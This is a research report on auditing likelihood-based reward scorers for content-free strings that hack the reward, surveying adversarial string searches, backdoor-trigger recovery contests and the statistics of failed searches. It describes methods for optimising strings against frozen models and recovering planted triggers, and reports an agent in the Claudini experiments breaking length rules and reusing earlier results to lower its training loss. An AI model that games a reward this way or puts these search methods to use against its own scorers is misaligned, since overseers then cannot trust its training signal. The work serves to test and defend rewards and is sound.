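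Even S ≤ W is a reasonable expectation rather than a theorem, because the proofs relating context to weight changes don't make a string a special case of an adapter. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that the effect of a piece of context on a transformer block's output for one query token equals that of a low-rank change to the block's weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends this to the kind of block used in Google's Gemma models. However, the required change depends on the query token and the rest of the context, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that different positions in a sequence need different changes. Ranard's adapter instead applies one fixed change at every position of every equation.

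The length of the slot also matters. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*) study one fixed token prompt used on every question and judged by the average log-probability of the answers. This is almost exactly the universal-string problem. They prove that prompts much shorter than the answers usually help little, and that much longer ones tend to make the model give the same answer to different questions. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's avoid both problems. Ranard asked forecasters to write roughly as much text as the missing ending contained, or less, so the slot is roughly in the range where neither limit rules out a useful string.

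The same paper proves that a prompt's performance carries over to new questions when the number of training questions exceeds the prompt's length, ignoring smaller factors. So a few hundred equations might be enough to fit a short string that works on new papers. An adapter has far more parameters and could need much more data.

### How good was the adapter?

Ranard doesn't give the adapter's rank (which determines how many weights it adds) or the number of equations used to train it. If the training papers came from the benchmark's pool, there were at most 113 of them, with about 1,140 equations.

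The fine-tuned scorer gained only 0.036 more than the original scorer gained from triple-length source text. The true difference could be close to zero, given the standard errors and because the two averages come from different sets of equations. Qwen3-8B may have had little left to learn about how such equations look, or the adapter may have been too small or had too little training data. We can't tell which from one training run. Repeating it with increasing amounts of data would help, because a gain that was still rising at the largest amount would show that A is well below W.

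In other respects the control favors the shortcut. The adapter could store much more about the habits of physics papers than would fit in a hundred characters, and the scorer also had source text to read. Training on the clipped score also meant the adapter could learn any overconfidence that clipping rewards, so a forecast that beats the control also beats some of what overconfidence could gain.

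To account for GPT-5.5's whole lift, a content-free string would have to gain 0.282, about 40% more than the fine-tuned scorer and roughly half as much as the true answer. A gain that large seems unlikely, so Ranard's narrow conclusion that a generic context or formatting trick doesn't explain GPT-5.5's result is well supported. The claim that content-free strings gain little has much less support. Even if the adapter is a perfect stand-in, it puts the limit at 0.200, two-thirds of the average GPT-5.5 forecast's lift. A universal string that gained 0.15 would be a serious flaw in a reward and would be consistent with every number in the audit.

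### Primed forecasts, odd strings and longer texts

Ranard names two kinds of attack that the control doesn't cover. One adds scorer-specific priming to a real forecast. GPT-5.5's forecasts score 0.271 below the true ending on average, and priming might close part of that gap without making the forecasts more accurate. We can't measure how much from the fine-tuned control, because its prompt contains no forecast to prime. Ranard points out that 16.3% of the forecasts already score −0.10 or better, close to the maximum of 0, so priming can add little to those scores, though it could still raise the rest.

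The other is an odd string that exploits behaviour no natural fine-tuning would reproduce. Ranard presents such strings as highly idiosyncratic, but the category may be broader if the effect of ordinary context also differs from position to position. Ranard argues that the scaffold limits the damage. Because the layout makes the scorer copy, a string that conveys nothing about the answer shouldn't come close to the true ending's score across many equations. This is plausible, but a string could distort training even if it scores far below the true ending.

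The margins are also much thinner on longer texts. Ranard ran a second experiment on 661 passages of mixed prose and mathematics from 40 papers. GPT-5.5 at high effort gained 0.035 per token over source text on the first 50 tokens of the continuation, and 0.011 over the first 400. For nano at high effort, the figures were 0.013 and 0.001. A fine-tuned control beats forecasts more easily here if the scorer reading the forecasts has not been fine-tuned, so Ranard suggests that a designer fine-tune the scorer on the forecast format before freezing it. This should also reduce the headroom. When Ranard fine-tuned both sides, the forecasts beat the control on the clipped score, most clearly for short continuations, but not on the unclipped score. The good result on equations may therefore not hold for proofs or chapters.

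### What the nano result means for a weak policy

Ranard gives no figure for nano against the fine-tuned scorer, but we can estimate one. At high effort, nano's forecasts gained 0.108 over nearby source text, which gained 0.096 over the empty scaffold. These add up to 0.204, about the same as the fine-tuned scorer's 0.200. At low effort, the sum is 0.176. Both sums are rough because the averages come from different subsets of the equations.

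Nano's forecasts contain information, since they beat source text of the same length under both scorers. But on average they give no more lift than an adaptation that involves no forecasting. If a universal string gave a lift of 0.15, a policy as good as GPT-5.5 would lose half its lift by writing that string instead of a forecast, so training would discourage the switch. A policy like nano would lose only 0.03 to 0.05, or almost nothing if the string gave a lift of 0.20. The incentive to keep forecasting is therefore weakest for a weak policy, and policies may be weak at the start of a training run.

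Honest improvement also adds little lift. Going from low to high effort raised nano's average hidden reasoning from 376 to 2,683 tokens, and its lift rose by 0.028. A stock phrase that added 0.03 to the lift of every forecast would therefore raise the reward about as much as this sevenfold increase in reasoning. The gains are also small for strong policies. Going from medium to high effort almost tripled GPT-5.5's reasoning, from 1,664 to 4,790 tokens, and raised its lift by 0.004.

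All of this assumes that such strings exist and that the policy would find them. Nobody has shown either for this scorer, and the one simple candidate that Ranard tried in the slot, nearby source text, did not improve the score. A cautious designer could still start training only with a policy whose forecasts already beat the fine-tuned control. That would reduce the incentive to replace forecasts with a stock string, but not the incentive to add one to them.

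## Do searches find exploits that are known to exist?

Suppose a designer runs the search missing from Ranard's audit, optimising strings directly against the frozen scorer, and finds none that raises the reward. Either no such string exists or the search was too weak to find one. To tell these apart, the designer can run the same search on a problem known to have a solution. If the search fails there too, its failure on the real scorer is only weak evidence that no such string exists.

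*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check the attacks used to test defences against adversarial inputs, which are inputs optimised to make a model fail. Researchers copy the defence as closely as possible but deliberately add a weakness, then run their original attack on the copy. If the attack doesn't find the weakness, they have little reason to trust its result on the original defence.

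### Test cases solved by brute force

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to text. The leading searches of the time often failed to make newer language models write a chosen word, and the team wanted to know whether the failures were due to the models or the searches.

They built test cases on GPT-2, a small model that was already old by then. They took snippets of Wikipedia that the model almost always continues with the same word, whatever comes before them. For example, it almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama". They then put short strings in front of each snippet, trying every possible string or a random million of them, and recorded the rare cases in which the next word changed. Putting "The first name [" in front of "Barack", for instance, would probably make the model close the bracket. Each rare continuation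 became a target with a known solution, the string that had produced it.

The team then gave the targets to two published searches. ARCA, which improves a string by swapping one token at a time, solved 11.1% of the cases. GBDA, which adjusts the probability of every token at every position and then draws strings from those probabilities, solved 3.1%. When the searches could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. The team had chosen targets that about one random string in a million would produce, so a million random guesses would have had a 63% chance of solving each case.

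These test cases resemble a likelihood reward in that other text separates the string from the word it has to change, just as Ranard's scaffold repeats the start of the equation between the forecast and the answer. But they are harder, because a string passes only if it makes the target the model's top choice, whereas a likelihood reward also gives credit for partial progress. The results are more than three years old, and searches have improved greatly since then.

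### Forcing ten random tokens

*Claudini* (2026) provides a more recent test. The task is to find a 15-token string that makes a frozen model assign high probability to a target of ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target, which is a likelihood reward with the sign reversed. In this report's terms, the target is the reference answer and the 15-token string is the auxiliary string.

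A near-perfect solution exists because the string has room for the target and five more tokens, enough for an instruction to repeat it. The paper compares 33 published search methods with new ones that AI coding agents wrote. Each agent proposed a method, ran it, looked at the loss and tried again, usually for about a hundred rounds. Every method had the same computing budget, enough for at most about 300,000 passes of the string and target through a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives results on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B.

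| Search | Loss | Typical probability of each target token |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method | 4.02 | 1.8% |
| The same method with tuned settings | 2.45 | 8.6% |
| Designed by GPT-5.5, without copying | 2.10 | 12% |
| Designed by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 77% |
| Designed by Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 79% |
| Designed by GPT-5.5, starting from a copy of the target | 0.04 | 96% |

The last column assumes that the losses are averages per token. The paper's formula is a sum over the ten tokens, but the results don't fit a sum. A model that spread its probability evenly over Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.9 per token, or 119 for the whole target. Several of the weakest methods score about 12, which is no better than chance if it is an average. If it were a total, those methods would be giving each random token a probability of about 30%, which is far too high for methods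 that came last.

The strongest published method, with its default settings, left the typical target token at a probability below 2% when 96% was possible. It achieved about two-thirds of the available improvement over chance, compared with about 80% for the tuned version and about 98% for the two best agent-designed searches. A designer relying on the published method in early 2026 would have seriously underestimated how much a string could change the scorer's output.

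Copying the target is the obvious solution, but only one agent, GPT-5.5, found it. Within eight attempts, it began starting the search from a string containing the target, and the researchers told it to stop because they wanted better optimisers. Most of the other searches start from arbitrary tokens and improve them step by step, and none of them found this solution. An audit of a likelihood reward should therefore start some searches from human-written strings, because a search that only edits arbitrary tokens can miss what a person would try first.

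The agents also relied heavily on earlier work. Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on its training targets when it had the full library of published methods, and 2.12 when it started with only one of those methods and internet access. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. Most of the progress came from combining known methods and tuning their settings, so further gains from the same approach seem likely.

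Even the best searches are unreliable. Opus 4.6's loss of 0.26 has a standard deviation of 0.4 across runs. Loss can't be negative, so a spread this large means the search solved most targets almost perfectly and did badly on a few. Results also vary between models. The same search had a loss of 4.49 on Llama-2-7B, even though the agent had used that model in development, and only 0.77 on Llama-3-8B, which was new to it. The strongest published method did better on Llama-2-7B, with a loss of 3.41. A search that works well on one scorer may therefore miss many exploits on another, so a designer has to measure its detection rate on the scorer that will supply the reward.

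### Searching for one string that works everywhere

All of these searches had a known target and could build a new string for each one. A search for a universal string has to find a single string that raises the probability of many different answers, including answers that were not used in the search.

No fixed string can bring the average loss on random targets below 11.9, the loss of a uniform guess, because nothing connects one target with the next. When a search in *Claudini* did better, it used a string that depended on the target and so carried information about it. Those strings are not content-free exploits, so their success doesn't show that any exist. The benchmark does measure how well a search can steer a frozen model's probabilities, which a search for one string that works on every target also has to do.

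A universal search takes more computation, because it has to score every candidate on many texts. An edit that helps on one text may also hurt on another. Even so, a comparison from October 2026 shows that universal searches don't always find less than searches that treat each text separately.

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a document and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. They searched for short strings that turn a confident, correct "yes" into a "no" when added to a document. The strings could not mention the subject of the question, so the right answer stayed the same. Across nine datasets, searching separately for each document succeeded on 58 of 180 documents (32%). They also used ten documents to search for a single string per dataset, and these strings flipped 114 of 264 new documents (43%).

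The universal strings did better on only four of the nine datasets, and their searches had a larger budget. Each could make up to 50,000 queries (5,000 candidates on ten documents), while a search on a single document could make 2,000. The success rate of the single-document searches was still rising when their budget ran out.

These results also test whether searches find exploits that are known to exist. On the dataset of encyclopedia entries, the universal string flipped 63% of new documents, while separate searches on 20 documents succeeded on only one. Both groups were random draws from the same pool, so the universal string would probably have worked on about 13 of those 20. The separate searches could have produced that string, since they used the same vocabulary, starting text and length limit. They therefore found a solution in about one of the 13 cases where one existed, a detection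 rate of roughly 8%. This estimate is rough because it rests on so few documents, but a dataset of full scientific papers gives a similar rate of about 10%.

The universal searches missed a lot too. The search on abstracts of scientific papers found a string that flipped 10% of new abstracts, while the string from the search on full papers flipped at least 90% of them. Both searches had the same budget, starting text and list of forbidden words. An audit that searched only the abstracts would have reported a minor weakness, even though its rules allowed a much stronger string. Perhaps changing a decision about a long paper takes a stronger string, which then works easily on a short abstract. Trying each dataset's best string on all the other datasets takes little extra work and can reveal what a search has missed.

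Liu and colleagues counted flipped decisions, and all their strings pushed Jev towards the same answer, "no". Under a likelihood reward, a universal string has to make a different answer more likely each time, which is probably harder. The comparison is evidence about how often searches miss exploits, but it doesn't show whether a likelihood scorer has any.

### How often do contestants recover planted strings?

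Another way to guarantee that an exploit exists is to plant one. An organiser trains a model to behave differently whenever a secret string appears, then challenges others to find the string. Published contests of this kind give some idea of how often searches succeed, although the rate depends on what counts as finding the string.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model. Each trigger made the model produce one of 100 target texts. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The best entries scored about 0.17 for similarity to the real triggers. Random sentences in the same style score between 0.14 and 0.17, so the contestants recovered essentially none of the planted triggers.

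But the winning team's strings made the model produce the target texts almost perfectly, scoring 0.987 out of 1, so the model evidently responded to many strings that nobody had planted. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the low recovery score as a reason to doubt that such methods can audit models reliably. That conclusion is fair if the auditor needs to know what an attacker planted. Someone testing a reward, however, can use any string that works, and by that measure the contest was almost a complete success.

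The contest also shows that a search's results depend heavily on how the team runs it. The winners used GCG, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. A standard version of GCG scored only 0.068 at producing the targets.

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, ran a contest closer to the universal-string problem. They trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different secret string that changed the model's behaviour on any prompt. Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The report mentions one exact recovery of a secret string and one that lacked only the final character, both by the same team. Across the five models, the best entry had 91% of the secret strings' effect, the second 84% and the third 65%. Five of the twelve entries had less than a quarter of the effect.

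Hidden triggers seem to be harder to find in larger models. In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three models with 671 billion parameters each, together with a small warm-up model, and invited people to find the triggers. Participants had the complete weights, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account. According to another contestant's report, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully solved the other two. We don't know how many people tried, so we can't calculate a success rate. Contestants also reported strings that reliably changed a model's behaviour but were not the planted triggers.

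An overly strict scoring rule can hide differences between searches. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that every baseline method scored zero on almost every language model when the model's output had to match the recovered target text exactly, so the researchers switched to a graded measure of similarity.

### Are planted exploits easier or harder to find than natural ones?

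Planting can make an exploit easier to find because training leaves traces in the weights. The top two teams in Rando and colleagues' contest compared the five copies and looked for tokens whose internal vectors had moved unusually far in one of them. For four of the copies, this cut the leading team's list of candidate tokens from about 32,000 to between 33 and 62. A natural exploit leaves no such trace because nobody trains it into the scorer on purpose. The organisers had also put the secret string in 25% of the training examples, although 5% is enough to make such a string work.

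Planted strings can also resemble one another inside the model. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won one track of the 2023 contest, found that a known trigger was a good starting point when searching for a string that would produce a different target, even when the two triggers had nothing visible in common (*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, 2024). Contestants also know that there is something to find, so they keep looking longer than an auditor might.

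On the other hand, a planted string can be harder to find because it is arbitrary. If only the exact string has any effect, a search that improves its candidates step by step gets no sign that it is getting closer. A natural exploit may have many variants that partly work, and a search needs to find only one. In one of Rando and colleagues' models, the leading team found a string that had a stronger effect than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. But natural exploits can also depend on their exact form. When Liu and colleagues removed or rearranged parts of their universal strings, no altered version flipped more than 4% of the documents.

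Planted exploits are also limited to those the organiser thinks of. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduces a contest on image models, notes that natural faults may not resemble planted triggers and describes testing on planted triggers as a basic sanity check. The detection rate for planted strings can therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural exploits, and the size of the gap depends partly on how the organiser plants the strings.

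### Measuring the detection rate on a likelihood scorer

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for a likelihood reward. A designer could start without planting an exploit. In Ranard's scaffold, replacing the forecast with the true ending raises the clipped score by 0.569 compared with leaving the slot empty. A search with access to the true ending, but started from arbitrary tokens, should be able to find a string that scores about as well. If it falls far short, there is little point in using it for the harder universal problem.

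Clipping the score could cause a search to miss a known exploit, because changes in a token's probability don't affect the score while that probability stays below the floor. The designer should therefore also run the search on the unclipped log-probability and check the resulting strings under the clipped score.

To measure detection of universal strings, the designer can plant them:

1. Make several copies of the scorer and choose a different secret string for each. Fine-tune each copy to give reference answers higher probability when its string is in the slot, and to match the original scorer's probabilities otherwise.
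2. Check on new texts that each secret string works. A copy that has only memorised its training answers will fail this check.
3. Fine-tune a few more copies in the same way but without a secret string, and mix them in with the others.
4. Give the copies one at a time to someone who doesn't know which is which. That person runs exactly the search planned for the real scorer, with the same budget, starting strings and stopping rule.
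5. Count how many of the planted copies yield a string that achieves, say, half of the planted lift on new texts. Count exact recoveries separately.

The searcher must not compare a copy with the original weights, which anyone can download for an open model such as Qwen3-8B. Otherwise the test would reward the trick that won Rando and colleagues' contest, which is useless against a natural exploit. If an AI agent runs the search, the designer should prevent it from accessing the final scoring. In one of the *Claudini* experiments, an agent that had run out of real improvements began using strings longer than the rules allowed and restarting from its earlier best results. This lowered its training loss but did not help on new targets.

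The designer should also test every string the searcher finds against the original scorer. If one works there, it is a natural exploit, and the planned search has already succeeded.

The limit on content-free gains under plain log-probability also limits how large an exploit a designer can plant. A copy that acted like Ranard's fine-tuned scorer after the secret string, and like the original otherwise, would have a universal exploit worth up to about 0.2 per token on the clipped score, or somewhat less, because Ranard's version also had source text to read. To plant a larger one, the designer would need either a better adapter or a copy that is worse when the string is absent, which would no longer closely match the real scorer.

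Smaller exploits matter too, and a search can miss them because of sampling noise. In Ranard's audit, the gain from nearby source text had a standard error of 0.006 over 731 equations. If a candidate string's effect varied as much from one equation to the next, its average over ten equations would have a standard error of about 0.05. A search that scored candidates on ten equations could easily overlook a string with a true gain of 0.03, about as much as GPT-5.4 nano gained from its extra reasoning. The designer should therefore plant exploits with gains of several sizes and report a detection rate for each size. Varying the length and wording of the strings would also help, as would letting some copies respond partially to strings that are nearly right.

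The number of copies limits how precisely the detection rate can be estimated. If the search succeeds on 14 of 20 copies, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. If it succeeds on all 20, the true rate could still be as low as about 83%. How much the detection rate should change anyone's belief about the scorer also depends on how likely an exploit seemed beforehand.

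Some of the copies could contain a string that works only next to a correct forecast, to imitate scorer-specific priming. A search could find such a string only by adding its candidates to real forecasts and measuring the change in score.

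## How far should a failed search move belief?

A failed search multiplies the odds that an exploit exists by the search's miss rate. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that a scorer has an exploit within the search's reach, and the search has a 90% chance of finding it if it exists. Of 200 such scorers, 100 would have an exploit, and the search would miss 10 of those. It would also find nothing on the other 100. The search would therefore have missed an exploit in 10 of the 110 failures, so the designer's probability should fall from 50% to about 9%.

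*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the general formula, using drug testing as the example. Let h be the prior probability that a drug is toxic, n the test's sensitivity (the chance that it reveals a toxic effect if the drug is toxic) and l its selectivity (the chance that it reveals none if the drug is safe). After a clean test, the probability that the drug is safe is l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h].

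For a search, h is the prior probability that an exploit exists, and n is the detection rate, the probability that the search finds an exploit if there is one. Selectivity should be close to 1, because the designer can test any string on fresh questions and discard it if it doesn't work. After a failed search, the odds that an exploit exists are therefore about h/(1 − h) × (1 − n).

The table shows the probability that an exploit exists, given that a search failed to find one. The two lowest detection rates are ARCA's in the GPT-2 test by Carlini and colleagues, first with strings of normal length and then with strings ten times as long.

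| Detection rate | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 30.6% | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

A failure by a search as weak as ARCA should hardly change anyone's belief. Even if a search had a 90% chance of finding an exploit that existed, its failure would only bring someone who was 90% sure of an exploit down to about even odds. A success is much more informative, since one string that works on fresh questions shows that an exploit exists.

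The answer also depends on the size of the exploit, because searches miss small ones more often. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that no exploit worth mentioning exists, a 30% chance that the best exploit gains about 0.03 per token, and a 20% chance that it gains about 0.15. If the search finds 20% of the small exploits and 90% of the large ones, a failure changes these probabilities to 65.8%, 31.6% and 2.6%. A large exploit is now very unlikely, but a small one is slightly more likely than before, because the search had an 80% chance of failing if there was a small exploit, compared with 76% overall.

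### When repeating the search stops helping

A second failed search multiplies the odds that an exploit exists by the miss rate again only if the two failures are independent. Often they aren't, because whatever made the first search miss an exploit also makes the second miss it.

Suppose 30% of possible exploits lie in a blind spot that every run shares, and each run finds 90% of the rest. A single run then misses 37% of exploits. The table starts from a prior of 50% and compares this case with one in which each run also misses 37% but the runs fail independently.

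| Failed runs | Independent failures | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 23.1% |
| No limit | approaches 0 | approaches 23.1% |

The limit is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, because no number of runs will find the exploits in the search's blind spot. Almost all the benefit of repetition comes from the second run.

Repetition also helps less than expected when some exploits are harder to find than others, even if none is completely out of reach. The exploits that remain unfound after several runs are mostly the hard ones. If the chance of finding an exploit in one run varies evenly from 0 to 1 across possible exploits, the probability that k runs all miss is 1/(k + 1). A 99% chance of finding the exploit then takes 99 runs, compared with seven if every exploit had the same 50% chance per run.

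Searches with similar designs seem to share blind spots. In *Claudini*, for example, none of the searches that edited arbitrary tokens found the solution of copying the target. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a similar problem on a benchmark where brute force had already measured how often each rare output occurs. For the rarest outputs, two methods that search for inputs triggering the output often found none, and so estimated a probability of zero for events known to happen. One method treated each token position separately and the other took a random walk through whole inputs, so using two different algorithms was not enough to avoid the problem.

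A designer can measure how much the searches' failures overlap by running every search on the same planted copies of the scorer. Suppose two searches each succeed on 14 of 20 copies. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about two copies. If they fail on the same six, the second search adds nothing. However, this test can't reveal kinds of exploit that both the designer and the searches miss, because the copies contain only the kinds of string that somebody thought to plant. The miss rate is 100% for any exploit that the search's rules exclude, such as a primed forecast in a search limited to content-free strings.

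### How certain is the detection rate?

The detection rate is itself an estimate, even when a search finds the planted string in 20 copies out of 20. A designer who only wants to know how low the true rate could be can use the one-sided 95% lower bound, which is 86%, slightly higher than the 83% from the two-sided interval. A search with an 86% detection rate would succeed 20 times in a row with probability 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. If the true rate is 86%, the search misses 14% of exploits, and a failure on the real scorer lowers a prior of 50% to about 12%.

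That figure is deliberately cautious because it uses the lower bound on the detection rate. A Bayesian would instead average over the possible rates. If all rates seemed equally likely before the test, 20 successes in 20 give an expected miss rate of 1/22, and a failed search then lowers the probability from 50% to about 4%. With the cautious method, getting from 50% to 1% would take about 300 copies with no misses.

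Adding that many copies is probably not the best use of the designer's time, because planted exploits may be easier to find than natural ones. If the search finds every planted string but only half of the natural exploits, a failed search still leaves a 33% probability that an exploit exists, and the designer won't discover the problem by planting more copies. After the first 20 or so, the designer should learn more by varying how the exploits are planted than by planting more in the same way.

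### Is a failure evidence at all?

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that, contrary to the common saying, absence of evidence is evidence of absence when a genuine search finds nothing. If finding bear tracks around a cabin is more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, then looking and finding no tracks must lower the probability of a visit, unless the prior was already 0 or 1. The argument doesn't establish how large the drop is.

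A failed search is evidence against an exploit only if the search was more likely to fail without the exploit than with it. If a friend staying at a cabin covers up any bear tracks, the absence of tracks is no evidence either way about whether a bear came by. An audit can have the same problem when its search is guided only by a clipped score. If the floor hides every partial improvement, the search would probably fail whether or not the exploit existed.

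The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a failed search, this ratio is the miss rate, or the probability of finding no exploit when one exists. If the search has a 1% chance of detecting an exploit, the ratio is 0.99, so its failure is evidence against an exploit but too weak to matter.

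Logic textbooks traditionally treat "nobody has proved otherwise" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak". In later work with Bayindir, they attribute part of the difference between weak and strong cases to how complete the source of information is. A railway timetable lists every stop, so if Hatfield isn't on it, the train almost certainly doesn't stop there. But a secret treaty could exist even if a newspaper archive doesn't mention it.

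If a search tries every possible string of one or two tokens and finds none that hacks the reward, that is strong evidence that no string of that length does. A failed search over 20-token strings is weaker evidence, because it can examine only a tiny fraction of them.

### Does the argument need a prior?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the Bayesian approach to evidence. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) argues that a result is a good indication that an error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected the error if it were present. She calls such a test severe. Severity is a property of the testing procedure, so it requires no prior. Mayo also considers personal degrees of belief a poor basis for settling scientific disputes.

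When a search can only succeed or fail, both sides of this disagreement use the same numbers. Severity is the detection rate, and the likelihood ratio is one minus the detection rate. The Bayesian then multiplies the prior odds by that ratio. The two sides disagree about whether to take this last step, and this can lead them to opposite verdicts.

Suppose a designer starts with a 1% probability that an exploit exists and runs a search with a detection rate of 11.1%. If the search fails, the probability falls to 0.9%, so a Bayesian is more than 99% confident that no exploit exists, but for Mayo that claim has barely been tested. Now suppose the prior and the detection rate are both 99%. If the search fails, the claim that no exploit exists has passed a severe test, yet a Bayesian still puts the probability of an exploit at about 50%. Mayo accepts this kind of divergence, writing in *Severe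 Testing* (2019) that highly well-tested claims and highly probable ones are different goals.

A designer deciding whether to start an expensive training run must estimate the probability of an exploit, which requires a prior. For likelihood rewards, any prior is largely a matter of judgement, because there is no record of earlier searches. The information-theoretic ceiling helps only with proper scores, and only when the scorer's error is known to be small. An audit should therefore report its miss rates and let readers apply their own priors. Readers can also calculate the prior they would need to reach a given level of confidence. If a search with a 90% detection rate finds nothing, the probability of an exploit falls below 1% only if the prior was below about 9%.

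Mayo's approach is more useful than recording only success or failure when a search finds a small gain. Suppose the best string gains 0.02 per token on fresh questions. To test the claim that no exploit gains as much as 0.05, the designer can plant exploits of that size and count how often the same search finds a gain above 0.02. If it does so in 18 of 20 copies, the estimated severity is 90%. A Bayesian would instead need the probability of a best gain of almost exactly 0.02 under each hypothesis, which requires a much more detailed model of the search.

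In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, Glymour points out a weakness in this measure. An ordinary statistical test fixes its cutoff in advance, so as the sample grows, the test becomes less likely to miss a real effect of a given size. Severity uses the observed result as its cutoff, which changes with the data. So if the real effect is exactly the size being tested, a rule that requires 90% severity will wrongly pass the claim 10% of the time, however large the sample. Glymour proposes requiring higher severity as the sample grows.

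Mayo also stresses that the value of a result depends on how it was produced. If a designer planned to report any gain above 0.03, found a string that gained 0.04, and then raised the threshold to 0.05, the search failed only because the designer changed the threshold. A detection rate measured with the original threshold no longer describes what the designer did. Fixing the threshold and budget before the search avoids this problem.

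### What the rule of three covers

When random sampling finds no exploits, it gives a numerical upper limit on how common they are. No other kind of search does this without planted exploits. If a fraction p of strings are exploits, n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 10,000 random strings contain no exploit, we can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than 0.03% of the distribution they were drawn from.

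Even a low rate can mean a huge number of exploits. There are about 3 × 10¹⁰³ strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, so if the draws were uniform over these strings, a rate of 0.03% would still allow about 10¹⁰⁰ exploits. The limit also applies only to the distribution that supplied the strings, so results from random tokens don't show how often a language model writing fluent prose would produce an exploit.

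The rule does not apply to the steps of an optimiser. A search such as GCG uses earlier scores to choose each candidate and changes only a few tokens at a time, so each candidate is nearly the same as the last. If the search gets stuck early, 300,000 evaluations might explore little more than one small group of similar strings. Entering n = 300,000 would give an upper limit of one in 100,000, but that rate would not describe any fixed distribution of strings.

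An optimiser's failure may still be much stronger evidence than a random sample's failure, since following the score can lead to strings that random draws would never produce. But the strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate, which the number of steps doesn't determine.

The designer can count independent restarts. If 50 runs from randomly chosen starting strings all fail, the chance that another such run would succeed is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to further runs of the same search. If that search has a blind spot, its success rate could be zero even though the scorer has many exploits.

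### Estimating rates too low to sample

Ordinary sampling can't distinguish between very small probabilities, because a modest sample will almost always contain no examples of an event, whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰ (Wu and Hilton, 2025). *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compared two alternatives on transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token, and could run the model only 65,536 times. The true rates, measured with about four billion samples, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

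Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes a rare event more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each result. Unlike an ordinary search, it can use its successes to estimate how often the event occurs. But it still has to find an input that triggers the event, so it misses the same inputs as the search it uses.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such an input. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. One version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

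Importance sampling gave better estimates in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton describe a case in which it would fail completely. If a model computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. But we can still easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. So we can sometimes estimate how common an event is without being able to find an example.

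Parulekar and Liu used the same benchmark to develop a newer method that searches the space of activations in stages. It produced fewer zero estimates than the input searches and overestimated less than Wu and Hilton's recombination method. However, the distribution it fitted didn't match the real activations in the tail, so it sometimes greatly underestimated the probability of rare events, which is more dangerous in an audit than overestimating it.

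These methods estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. The strings in a failed search also have graded scores, and recording only "nothing found" discards the information in the near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used such information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that would appear only after many more queries. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a harmful output, then converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

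Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the tests of this kind for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, forecasts were that close 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

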